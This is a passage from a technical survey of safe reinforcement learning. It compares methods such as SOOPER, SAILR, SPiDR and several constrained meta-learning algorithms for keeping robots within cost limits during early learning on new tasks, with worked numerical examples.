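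where $m$ is the number of values that describe a state, $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances, $\beta_N$ is the error-bar multiplier for the full run of $N$ episodes, and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the statistical model. Take some illustrative values: $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 9$, $\beta_N = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Then $\lambda = 7{,}920$. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add a charge of about 7.9 at every step, when no real step can cost more than 1. With this constant, the prior policy would run almost all the time until the model was extremely accurate.

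The practical version of SOOPER is less strict. It trains an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. The experimenters choose $\lambda$. On the cart-pole task, higher values kept the cost within the budget more reliably but reduced the reward. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the theorem doesn't apply when that happens. Wendl and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice, so the evidence that this version is safe comes more from experiments than from the proof.

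### How well it works

The main experiments cover five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with two different bodies, steering a small robot among hazards, and driving a race car. In each, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy under the wrong dynamics and then let the system keep learning under the right ones. For the cart-pole task, they varied the pole's length and the motor's strength. For the race car, the first simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

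The reported cost for each method is the highest it reached at any time during learning, which is the right measure for early safety because one bad stretch is enough to fail. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that did so. Each cost is an average over 128 episodes, usually with five training runs per method, so it estimates the expected cost well but does not show how often single episodes exceeded the budget.

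SOOPER also worked with other kinds of prior policy and input. In one test, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on a fixed set of 2 million recorded steps from a navigation task, with no simulator. SOOPER improved on that policy and outperformed the alternatives while staying safe. In another test, the system's only input was three small greyscale camera images of the cart and pole at a time. It reached nearly the best possible reward, and Wendl and colleagues report that it was the only method tested that respected the constraint throughout learning. The other methods started from the same prior policy, so a safe start was not enough to keep them within the constraint once learning began to change the policy.

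The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. It received a safety penalty for leaving the arena or hitting a tyre, and the penalty for hitting a tyre rose with speed. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average safety penalty stayed within the set limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 real steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

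Five runs on one car are modest evidence about rare accidents, but they show that the method can cope with real delays and with disturbances that the theory leaves out. In simulations, Wendl and colleagues also added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks, even though the prior policies had been trained without such errors.

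A good prior policy can also speed up learning. In a version of the navigation task with a goal half the usual size, systems that learned their new policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as both its starting point and its fallback. A system that started from a trained policy but used simple braking as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

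### Earlier methods and what they lack

The closest predecessor is SAILR, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021). It also hands control to a backup policy, and decides when to do so by comparing the risk of taking the proposed action with the risk of following the backup policy from the same state. Suppose the backup policy has a 2% chance of eventually failing from the current state, or 2.5% if the system first takes the proposed action. If the difference of 0.5 percentage points exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the backup policy takes over. Where the backup policy would fail anyway, the difference is close to zero, so the system may take the proposed action.

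If the estimates are accurate, the combined policy's probability of failure exceeds the backup policy's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold $\eta$ of 0.1 percentage points could add up to 10 percentage points over an episode. Setting the threshold to zero removes the extra risk, but then the system can't take any action riskier than the backup policy's, however safely the episode has gone so far.

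In simulations with a two-legged running robot, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations than the standard constrained methods. A simple rule based on the robot's height prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Training with a backup policy that planned several steps ahead avoided this problem. A shield, which blocks or replaces individual actions, can also leave a learned policy dependent on it.

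*CRPO*, one of the standard solvers in the SOOPER experiments, has no fallback. *CRPO* (2020) proves that the solver's error in meeting the constraint shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, so halving the error takes four times as many updates. The guarantee gives no useful limit on the error in the first few updates. When Wendl and colleagues added SOOPER's check to CRPO, the combination learned safely, but more slowly than SOOPER and with lower final performance.

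Another approach uses pessimistic estimates of danger without a safe policy to fall back on. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a network called a safety critic to overestimate the probability that an action leads to failure. If the estimate is too high, the system draws another action from its policy, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The method needs no information about danger except a signal that a failure has occurred.

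The method reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier ones, but it did not protect the first episodes. Even with a tolerated failure probability of zero, failures occurred early, and the failure rate dropped below the limit only after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. The critic cannot reliably overestimate danger before it has learned to recognize it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns only from failing cannot avoid some failures. For their hardest task, a walking robot, they started every method from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

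### Where safe prior policies come from

A cautious starting policy can come from recorded data. Training on a fixed data set does no harm in itself, but the policy can go wrong in situations that the data do not cover. The usual remedy is to penalize actions where the learned model is uncertain, which keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour. Someone still has to collect the data safely. For the race car, the ten minutes of driving came from a policy trained in a simulator.

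A simulator avoids that problem, but it never matches reality exactly. The standard response is domain randomization, which means training on many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction and motor strength. The policy usually has to meet the constraint only on average over these versions. As with an average over tasks, it can pass and still fail badly in the version closest to reality.

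As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, set out to make this kind of training safe before any contact with the real system. They prove that the real cost of a policy is limited by its simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch:

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of an action, and $L$ limits how fast the future cost changes with the state. Calculating $D$ requires real data, so SPiDR instead gives several simulators the same state and action and measures how much their predictions vary. It adds a multiple of that variance to the cost of the step, which teaches the policy to avoid places where the predictions differ. If four simulators predict speeds of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 after a turn, the variance is 0.085, and a multiplier of 10 adds 0.85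 to the cost of the turn. If all four predict 1.0, nothing is added.

The guarantee requires the mismatch to be bounded and the multiplier to be large enough for the variance to cover it. If all the simulators omit the same effect, they could make identical, wrong predictions, and SPiDR would add no penalty. However, on one simulated race-car task whose training simulator left out relevant physical effects, SPiDR was the only method to satisfy the constraint.

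As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on two real robots, with five trials per policy on a race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot. SPiDR met the safety constraint on both. Ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, which shows that a policy can score well in simulation and still be unsafe in its first real episode. On the walking robot, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while another method designed to be robust to mismatches between simulation and reality completed about 12% of its trials and fell in the rest.

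Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the prior policies for their five simulated tasks. SPiDR supplies a safe first episode, and their own method then improves on it.

A system can also learn a cautious policy, or the constraint itself, from a third source, which is demonstrations by someone who already performs the task safely. Wendl and colleagues list this option, but their experiments use simulators and recorded data. A small error can take a policy that imitates a person into situations the person never entered, a weakness it shares with policies trained on other recorded data.

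### The price in reward

At first the system earns little more reward than the prior policy does. On the real race car, that was about half of what it earned after training. The loss is larger when the prior policy is more cautious, and a policy of standing still earns nothing. But the loss need not be permanent. SOOPER was started from three prior policies with different degrees of caution on a simulated navigation task, and it reached about the same final reward and met the constraint each time.

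Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward SAILR still loses after training succeeds fully. If $P$ is the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger the backup policy, the loss in total reward is at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss is at most a share $2P$ of that maximum. If the best policy would trigger the backup policy in 5% of cases, the system could lose up to 10% of the maximum reward. If it nearly always would, the limit is larger than the maximum reward and therefore uninformative. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR comes with no conditions under which the backup policy's interventions become rare. SOOPER's interventions become rarer as its model improves.

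SPiDR's penalty can rule out actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and its theorem does not limit how much reward this loses. The loss was small in the experiments. On the real race car, caution even increased the reward, because the faster policies from ordinary domain randomization often overshot the target. If the penalty is so high that no policy fits the budget, the designer needs a better simulator or a safe way to learn from real data.

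### When the prior policy is wrong

Suppose the budget is 10 and the prior policy's true expected cost is 15. If the model predicts a high cost, the check switches to the prior policy at the first step, and the expected cost is 15. If the model wrongly predicts a cost of 8, the system also tries new actions, which may add to the cost. The check can't help in either case, because it can only switch to the prior policy, which is already over budget. Later data will reveal the error, but only after the first episodes have exceeded the budget.

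A safety margin can absorb moderate errors, as the tests with noisy commands and mismatched dynamics show. But every successful run started from a prior policy that was conservative enough, so the tests don't show what happens when that policy is unsafe.

An overconfident model is a separate danger, even when the prior policy is safe from its usual starting point. The car may enter a turn too fast because all the networks predict good grip, and by the time the prior policy takes over, no steering or braking can stop the car from hitting the tyres. The prior policy must be able to recover from the states the new policy reaches, and only an accurate worst-case estimate ensures this.

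The constraint itself can also be wrong. Wendl and colleagues extend their theory to constraints that the system must learn, which again requires error bars that contain the true values. If someone moves a tyre before the first run, a prior policy that follows a fixed route past the old positions may hit it, while one that slows down near any solid object could still be safe.

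## What kinds of constraint knowledge can be carried from old tasks to a new one?

From the same earlier tasks, a car could learn both a fixed route past the tyres and a habit of slowing down near solid objects, but only the habit still helps once the tyres move. How safely a system starts a new task therefore depends on how it represents what it has learned. It may store this knowledge as starting parameters, a policy, an estimate of risk, a belief about which task it faces, or an explicit rule.

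### Starting parameters

In its original form, model-agnostic meta-learning ignores harm. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, built cost limits into both of its loops. In the inner loop, their algorithm, Meta-CPO, makes five updates on each training task with constrained policy optimisation. Each update moves the parameters from $\theta$ to the $\theta'$ that solves

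$$\max_{\theta'}\; g^\top(\theta'-\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 \le \delta, \quad b + a^\top(\theta'-\theta) \le 0,$$

where $g$ is the direction in which reward rises fastest, $a$ is the direction in which cost rises fastest, and $b$ is the current cost minus the limit. The bound $\delta$ keeps the step short, because both directions are reliable only near $\theta$. Suppose the policy's cost is 8, the limit is 10, and a step in the most rewarding direction adds 4 to the cost per unit of length. The step can then be at most half a unit long. If no short step meets the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

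The outer loop adjusts the starting parameters so that the adapted policies earn more reward, on average over the training tasks, while their average cost stays within the limit. This requires computing how a small change in the starting parameters would alter the solution of every inner problem. The software Cho and Sun used for this could handle only small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Because of the software, they also had to measure step size by the change in parameters instead of the change in behaviour, which can undermine the method's guarantee of steady improvement.

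Cho and Sun also tested Meta-CPO outside the training settings. In one simulated task, a car earns reward for driving in a circle while avoiding walls and hazards. Training used three to seven hazards. The test used seven to twelve, with a wider circle and a cost limit of 5 instead of 10. Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit, while the other methods were unstable or failed. The hazard counts in training and testing overlap only at seven, so the test was harder than Cho and Sun suggest when they describe the new tasks as belonging to the training distribution.

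The results are from three training runs and include a few updates on the new task. Meta-CPO limits the cost of the adapted policies but not of the starting policy, which collects the data for those updates, so the method does not ensure that the first episodes stay within either limit.

Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap with an algorithm called C-MAML. It imposes one limit on the adapted policies and another on the starting policy:

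$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[J_C^p(\pi_p)\big] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_C^p(\pi)\big] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting policy, $\pi_p$ is its adapted version for task $p$, and both averages are over the training tasks. A safety critic estimates the starting policy's cost after training on that policy's own episodes across many tasks. Daaboul and colleagues apply the method to constraints that hold in every task, such as a ban on twisting a robot's joints too far, because conflicting constraints could make it hard to find a starting policy that is safe in every task.

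C-MAML was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among ten hazards and ten vases, with a cost limit of 5. Over ten updates, its average cost stayed close to the limit. Robots that started from ordinary meta-learning, or from a policy trained in the usual constrained way, adapted faster but caused more harm. The limit on the starting policy made costs more consistent, though some breaches remained. The environment has 106 layouts and the results cover 106 tasks, so the robot was apparently tested on layouts it had already practised on. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about transfer than Cho and Sun's.

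### Why an average over tasks does not protect any one task

Both methods limit an average over tasks, and so does the theory. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantees for meta-learning under constraints. In their setting, tasks arrive one at a time, and a constrained algorithm makes $M$ updates on each. After each task, their method, Meta-SRL, revises the starting policy and the size of the updates for the next one. The guarantee concerns the average violation over $T$ tasks,

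$$\bar R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_C^t(\hat\pi_t) - d_t\big),$$

where $d_t$ is the budget for task $t$ and $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that the algorithm returns at the end of that task. In an idealized version, where the system learns each task's best policy once the task is over, the bound is

$$\bar R \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2}\right).$$

The quantity $D^2$ measures how far the best policies for the separate tasks lie from the best common starting point. More experience tightens the bound much only when the earlier tasks are alike. If $D^2 = 0.01$, going from 100 tasks to 1,000 cuts the larger square root from 0.24 to 0.13, but if $D^2 = 1$, it falls only from 1.02 to 1.00.

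Errors can cancel out between tasks, as they can between episodes. For example, if nine tasks end 1 unit under budget and the tenth ends 9 units over, $\bar R$ is zero. The sum also counts only the policy returned at the end of each task, not the episodes that led up to it. As with CRPO, which Meta-SRL runs within each task, the bound is weakest when only a few updates have been made.

One assumption works against early safety. The starting policy must give every action at least some fixed probability in every state, because the bound becomes infinite if the policy never takes an action that the best policy needs. Suppose that probability is 1% and a fatal action is available at each of 100 steps. The system has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in the first episode. Lowering the minimum to 0.01% reduces that chance to about 1%, but any positive minimum leaves some risk.

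In experiments on Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes, Meta-SRL reached high reward and low violations sooner than several simpler ways of choosing a starting policy, even when the tasks had little in common. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, a policy taken from another task earned high reward but did not satisfy both constraints. Averaging the policies from earlier tasks worked badly even when the tasks were similar, and Khattar and colleagues suggest that interference between tasks may be the reason. These results favour learning a starting policy over copying one, but because they concern how fast violations decline, they don't establish whether the first episodes avoid violations.

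*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses safety during each task by masking unsafe actions. A mask helps only if the system can already identify which actions are unsafe in the new task.

### A safe policy and a rule for changing it

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average with a separate condition for every task. During training, their starting policy must satisfy

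$$J_C^\tau(\pi) \le d_\tau + \delta_c \quad \text{for every task } \tau,$$

where $\delta_c$ is an allowance that the designer can set to zero. With a zero allowance, the first episode is safe on any task in the family, without any knowledge of which task it is.

The later episodes rely on the update rule. Most constrained methods search for each new policy numerically, but Xu and Zhu derived a formula for it. With one constraint, the new probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

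$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(f(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

The network's current score for the action is $f$. The reward advantage $A_r$ and the cost advantage $A_c$ are the extra reward and extra cost that the action brings compared with the policy's average choice in that state. The multiplier $u$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and $\eta$ controls how far one update can move the policy.

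Suppose a robot currently goes fast or slow with equal probability. Going fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, going slow has −1 and −2, and $\eta = 2$. If the update gives cost a weight of 0, the probability of going fast rises to 73%. A weight of 0.5 leaves it at 50%, because the extra cost exactly offsets the extra reward, and a weight of 1 lowers it to 27%. The algorithm sets the weight so that the new policy stays within the cost budget. A larger $\eta$ makes every change smaller. With $\eta = 20$ and a weight of 0, the probability rises only to 52%.

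Xu and Zhu call their guarantee "anytime" because it covers every policy used during adaptation. If the current policy is within the budget and $\eta$ is large enough, the next policy is also within the budget and earns at least as much reward. Repeating the argument from the first policy onward covers the whole sequence.

This safety has a price in reward. With a zero allowance, the theory compares the adapted policy with the best policy that stays some distance inside the budget, and not with the best feasible one. A larger allowance restores the comparison with the best feasible policy but permits a violation of up to

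$$\frac{4\gamma\,\alpha\,A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R,$$

where $A_c^{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage, $\alpha$ is a constant and $R$ depends on the task distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, so the permitted violation is small only if the other factors are tiny. The same expression sets the distance inside the budget when the allowance is zero.

The experiments covered three simulated walking or running robots and three collision-avoidance tasks. Xu and Zhu plotted the highest cost on any test task, which is a better measure than the average because an average can look safe even when one task is unsafe. They report strict compliance with the constraints, with training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than with existing methods. These speed-ups are in computing time, not in the number of episodes a system needs.

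Ni and Kamgarpour object that the guarantee assumes the test task is already known. The update formula supports their objection, because both advantages in it belong to the new task, and computing them exactly requires knowing how that task works. In practice, the system has to estimate them from its first few episodes. If the robot in the example has not yet encountered the hazard, it may estimate a cost advantage of zero for both speeds. The weight on cost then has no effect, and the update raises the probability of going fast to 73%, although the true cost warrants caution. Xu and Zhu's formula has no term that allows for such errors, as SOOPER's pessimism does.

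Still, this method stayed safe when Ni and Kamgarpour used it as a baseline on ten small grid worlds with unknown levels of random disturbance. But every method in that comparison started with a policy designed for the most disturbed grid in the family, at a level of 0.5, while the test grids clustered around 0.3. Starting with that policy may have kept the method safe despite errors in the estimates.

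Like Xu and Zhu, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a single policy is safe on every task in the family. They give the example of a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. If half the tasks require driving on the left and half on the right, no such policy exists unless the car can tell from what it sees which rule applies.

### Knowledge of danger, separate from any goal

A system can also carry over an estimate of which actions are dangerous. The safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues failed to protect early episodes because it had to learn about danger from failures on the task itself. *MESA* (2021) was an early attempt to train such a critic on other environments first. It trains the critic to adapt quickly, using recorded data from several environments with different dynamics. It then adjusts the critic with a small data set from the new environment. Finally, the system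 learns its task there, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates a proposed action as too risky.

In five simulated domains, this reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier algorithms, without hurting performance on the task. The result showed that estimates of risk can transfer to unfamiliar dynamics. However, the second phase needs data from the new environment before the protected learning begins. If a robot has to bump into things to collect those data, the collisions are part of its first attempts at the task.

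*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), by Yang and colleagues, carries over behaviour instead. A policy called the guide first learns to explore safely, without any task reward, in a setting where violations do no damage. When the real goal becomes known, a second policy, the student, starts learning to reach it. The student begins by imitating the guide, which also helps choose actions while the student is unreliable. The guide's influence fades as the student improves.

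A guide policy trained without a goal has an advantage over a policy reused from one particular task. A delivery robot that has only driven to the kitchen has not learned to avoid hazards near the lift, whereas a guide trained by exploring the whole building may have learned to avoid hazards in both places. Like any prior policy, though, the guide can be unsafe where the new environment differs from the old one. If the new building has a staircase where the old one had a corridor, the guide may steer the robot down the stairs.

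### A belief about which task this is

The best way for a system to stay safe often depends on how sure it is about its task. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, built an algorithm called ISDAC on this idea. They describe the system's situation by its physical state $x$ and its belief $b$, the probability it assigns to each possible task. After every step, Bayes' rule raises the probability of tasks that fit the latest observation well and lowers that of the others.

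Suppose a car approaches a bend on a surface that either grips or is icy. Taking the bend at speed is safe if the surface grips and always causes a crash if it is icy. If the car's system assigns equal probability to both surfaces, it estimates a 50% chance that the fast turn is safe. The car then brakes lightly and slows as it would on a surface that grips. This result has a 90% probability if the surface grips and 10% if it is icy, so the estimated probability of grip rises to 90%. A second test with the same result raises it to almost 99%. A rule that requires a 95% chance of safety would therefore block the fast turn after one test and allow it after two, even with the car at the same place and speed.

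ISDAC calculates this chance with methods from reachability analysis, which studies whether a system can be kept out of a set of bad states. Write $s = (x,b)$ for the combined state. The highest achievable probability of never breaking the constraint, after taking action $a$, satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = g(s)\sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s_o,a').$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the next observation, and $s_o$ combines the new physical state with the updated belief. Under this equation, safely gathering information adds to an action's value. Braking early has a high value because it leads to beliefs under which the car can choose well.

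A computer cannot usually solve this equation exactly, so ISDAC uses neural networks. One compresses the history into a few numbers that stand in for the belief, and another estimates $Q$. A task policy proposes actions meant to earn reward. If the estimated safety of a proposed action falls below $1-\delta$, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. In a new task, all the parameters stay fixed and only the history changes.

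ISDAC learns a version of $Q$ that discounts the future, which makes training stable but can hide distant dangers. The discounted value equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. With a discount factor of 0.99, this time averages about 100 steps, so an action that makes a crash unavoidable 300 steps later would still have a value of 0.951 and pass a 95% threshold. A factor closer to 1 reduces the error, and Li and colleagues prove that the error disappears in the limit.

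The calculation also depends heavily on the initial belief. If only 1% of the training tasks had ice, the car would start out 99% confident that the surface was good and take the first bend at speed without testing the grip. This would be disastrous on an icy task, even though it is reasonable on average over the training tasks. SOOPER would plan for ice until its data ruled it out.

In the main experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to match a target speed, which varied between 0 and 3 across tasks, without exceeding a speed limit of 1.5. Reward and safety therefore conflicted only when the target was above the limit. The runner trained on 100 targets and was tested on 30 others. Li and colleagues compared ISDAC with PEARL, a standard method that infers the task from history but has no safety mechanism, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to keep the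 expected cost within a limit.

PEARL earned high reward but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less, but its violations stayed well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero and still earned competitive reward. At low target speeds, where obeying the limit does not reduce reward, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL. The results were similar on a simpler test in which the robot had to run either forwards or backwards with a speed limit of 6.

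These results, from three training runs, are good evidence that a safety filter can keep working when the goal changes. They are much weaker evidence that beliefs help with unknown dangers. Only the target differed between the HalfCheetah tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's body stayed the same. The safest action therefore depended only on the robot's physical state, and a system with no belief about the task could have learned it. A direct test would vary the speed limit or the ground friction without telling the system. The published results also do not separate the first episode on a task from later ones.

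Li and colleagues could not get the methods of Cho and Sun, Khattar and colleagues, and Xu and Zhu to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of experience, so they left those methods out of the comparison. It is therefore still unclear whether beliefs transfer more safely than starting parameters.

### Rules inferred from other people's behaviour

All the methods described so far need a cost signal, at least in training. Inverse constraint learning instead infers the constraint from demonstrations. For example, if a demonstrator who wants to reach a goal quickly takes a twelve-step route when a six-step one was available, something on the shorter route is probably forbidden.

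A single demonstration doesn't show which constraint made the person take the longer route. Suppose the shorter route crosses four squares that the person avoided. In a second task, with a different goal, the person walks across the first two, and in a third task across the fourth. Only the third square can still be the forbidden one. Demonstrations with several goals can together reveal a constraint that none of them identifies alone, and the system can obey it in its first episode with a new goal. Liu and Zhu apply meta-learning to this problem in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so that the system needs only a few demonstrations of a new task to adapt what it inferred from earlier ones.

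The inference depends on a correct assumption about what the demonstrator wanted. If the person took a longer route for the view, the system will learn to avoid a harmless square, which lowers its reward but does no damage. It is more dangerous for the system to treat a hazard as permitted, which may happen if the person never had a reason to go near it and so never visibly avoided it. A pessimistic system could avoid every square that no demonstrator has crossed, but then it could explore very little.

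Whether a rule carries over to a new task depends as much on its form as on its accuracy. "Avoid the third square" is useless once the obstacles move, but "avoid red squares" still works if the system can see colours and the hazards stay red.

### Changes of goal, dynamics and constraint

A new task can differ from the old ones in its goal, dynamics or constraint, and these changes affect each kind of knowledge differently.

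| What the system carries | New goal | New dynamics | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | Usable after some updates | Usable after some updates if the tasks are similar | Can adapt to a tighter limit, but the first episodes may exceed it |
| Safe policy with an update rule | Safe at first; later safety depends on the estimates | Safe at first only if the policy was safe under these dynamics too | Safe at first only if the policy also meets the new constraint |
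| Risk estimate | Mostly still valid | Needs data from the new environment | Must be learned again if different things are harmful |
| Guide policy | Still safe where it has explored | May fail | May fail |
| Belief about the task | Worked in simulation | Should work for dynamics seen in training | Should work for constraints seen in training |
| Inferred rule | Still valid | Still valid, but obeying it may take new skills | Wrong until someone corrects it |

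A change of goal is the easiest case, because the same things are still dangerous. The main risk is that the new goal leads the system into places where it has no experience.

A change in dynamics can alter how a system must act to satisfy a constraint without altering the constraint itself. For example, a car must avoid hitting the tyres on both a dry track and a wet one, but it has to brake earlier on the wet one. A policy learned on the dry track combines the rule with the braking that satisfied it there, so it can fail on the wet track. A system that stores the rule separately has to relearn only the braking, though it may hit a tyre while doing so.

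If the new task differs only in having a lower cost limit, an old estimate of a policy's expected cost is still useful because the system can compare it with the new limit. For example, a policy with an expected cost of 8 meets a limit of 10 but not a limit of 5. A system that has this estimate can switch to a more cautious policy before the first episode.

Old knowledge can mislead a system if different things are harmful in the new task. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned in fifty homes that it may drive over rugs, but the fifty-first home has a rug that would be ruined if the robot drove over it. If the rug looks like the others, the robot has no reason to avoid it until it has done some damage, and experience in fifty more ordinary homes would only make it more confident that the rug is safe to drive over. To protect this rug, either the robot must stay off any rug it has not asked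 about, or the owner must tell it about the exception before it starts.

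## How much does experience of other tasks help, at best?

Experience of earlier tasks can provide a safe first policy and shorten the search for a better one. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, handles these two benefits separately, so we can calculate how much each helps. It builds on a method from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) for tasks without constraints.

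### A set of candidates and one safe policy

Training takes place in a simulator. The algorithm draws thousands of tasks from the task distribution and selects a smaller set of reference tasks, so that nearly every task it drew lies close to one of them. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between them in the reward or cost of a step, the probabilities of the starting states, or the probabilities of what follows an action. If a robot's wheels slip 10% of the time in one task and 12% in another, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.02.

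For each reference task, the algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy, which becomes a candidate for the new task. It also learns one safe policy that keeps a margin of at least $\xi$ inside the budget on every reference task. One way to find this policy is to keep correcting it on the task where it currently violates this requirement most. With each candidate, the algorithm stores four predictions: the expected reward and margin of both the candidate and the safe policy on that candidate's reference task.

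The system can use its predictions about the safe policy to reject a candidate without running it. Suppose the safe policy has a margin of 3 on a dry surface and 1 on an icy one. If its average margin on the new task settles near 1, the surface is probably not dry, and the system can discard the candidate trained for dry surfaces.

### Shifting weight towards a candidate

On the new task, the system starts with the safe policy $\pi_s$. It selects the candidate $\pi_c$ with the highest predicted reward and runs a mixture of the two:

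$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_c .$$

At the start of each episode, a mixture policy selects the candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise. The selected policy controls the whole episode. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero.

After each episode, the system compares the average reward and margin since its last change with the predictions. It drops the candidate if either average differs from its prediction by more than

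$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n\,(1-\gamma)^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes since the last change, $K$ is the planned total and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. (This and the next calculations leave out a small allowance $\varepsilon$ for errors made in training.) It then returns to the safe policy and selects the next candidate. If the candidate survives, the system raises its weight once

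$$n \ge \frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v^2},$$

where $v$ is the predicted margin of the current mixture. At that point the statistical error has shrunk to a quarter of $v$.

A worst-case calculation determines the first weight. Take a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a predicted margin of 1 for the safe policy. When the first wait ends, the observed margin is within 0.25 of the prediction and the true margin is within 0.25 of the observed one, so the true margin is at least 0.5. The system has not yet run the candidate, so it assumes the lowest possible margin, which is $-1/(1-\gamma) = -10$. The mixture stays within the budget in expectation if

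$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5 - \alpha\times 10 \ge 0,$$

which gives $\alpha = 1/21$, or about 5%. After that, each step raises the odds on the candidate by half, so the weight goes from 4.8% to 7.0%, 10.1% and 14.4%.

The guarantee covers the expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy. About one episode in 21 runs the untested candidate, and the algorithm cannot stop it partway, whereas SOOPER can hand back control mid-episode. In the worst case, the candidate exceeds the budget by 10 every time. The violation rate is then at least 4.8% and the excess cost at least 0.48, even though the expected cost stays within the budget and the policy counts as feasible.

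The system may also be slow to detect such a candidate. Suppose the safe policy performs as predicted, and the candidate has a predicted margin of 0 but a true margin of −10. If the candidate has a weight of 1/21, the average margin is only 0.48 below the prediction. With $K = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the test needs about 14,000 episodes to detect the difference, and the candidate controls roughly 670 of them. A test that used only the episodes the candidate controlled would need about 32.

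### How long the first step takes

With the same values, $\ln(4K/\delta)$ is 15.9 and the first wait is 50,864 episodes, so the system runs the safe policy alone for just over half of its 100,000 episodes. If the candidate has a predicted margin of zero, as a policy that uses its whole budget would, the next wait is about 56,000 episodes, and the run ends with the candidate's weight still at 1/21. The algorithm returns the average of all the policies it ran, which picks the candidate about 2.3% of the time. In a run of a million episodes, the candidate's weight would pass one half only after nearly 900,000 episodes.

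Planning a shorter run barely reduces the number of episodes required before the first change, because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. Even with $K = 10$, the rule requires more than 21,000 episodes. The first ten attempts at a new task therefore all use the safe policy, so the candidates add neither reward nor risk.

The wait is long because the theorem allows for any pattern of costs, including a rare disaster. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary statistics would need only about 60 episodes to estimate the mean to within 0.25 with 95% confidence. But that estimate could miss a policy that is harmless in 999 of 1,000 episodes and has a very high cost in the other one. A designer who shortens the wait is assuming that the new task has no such rare, high costs.

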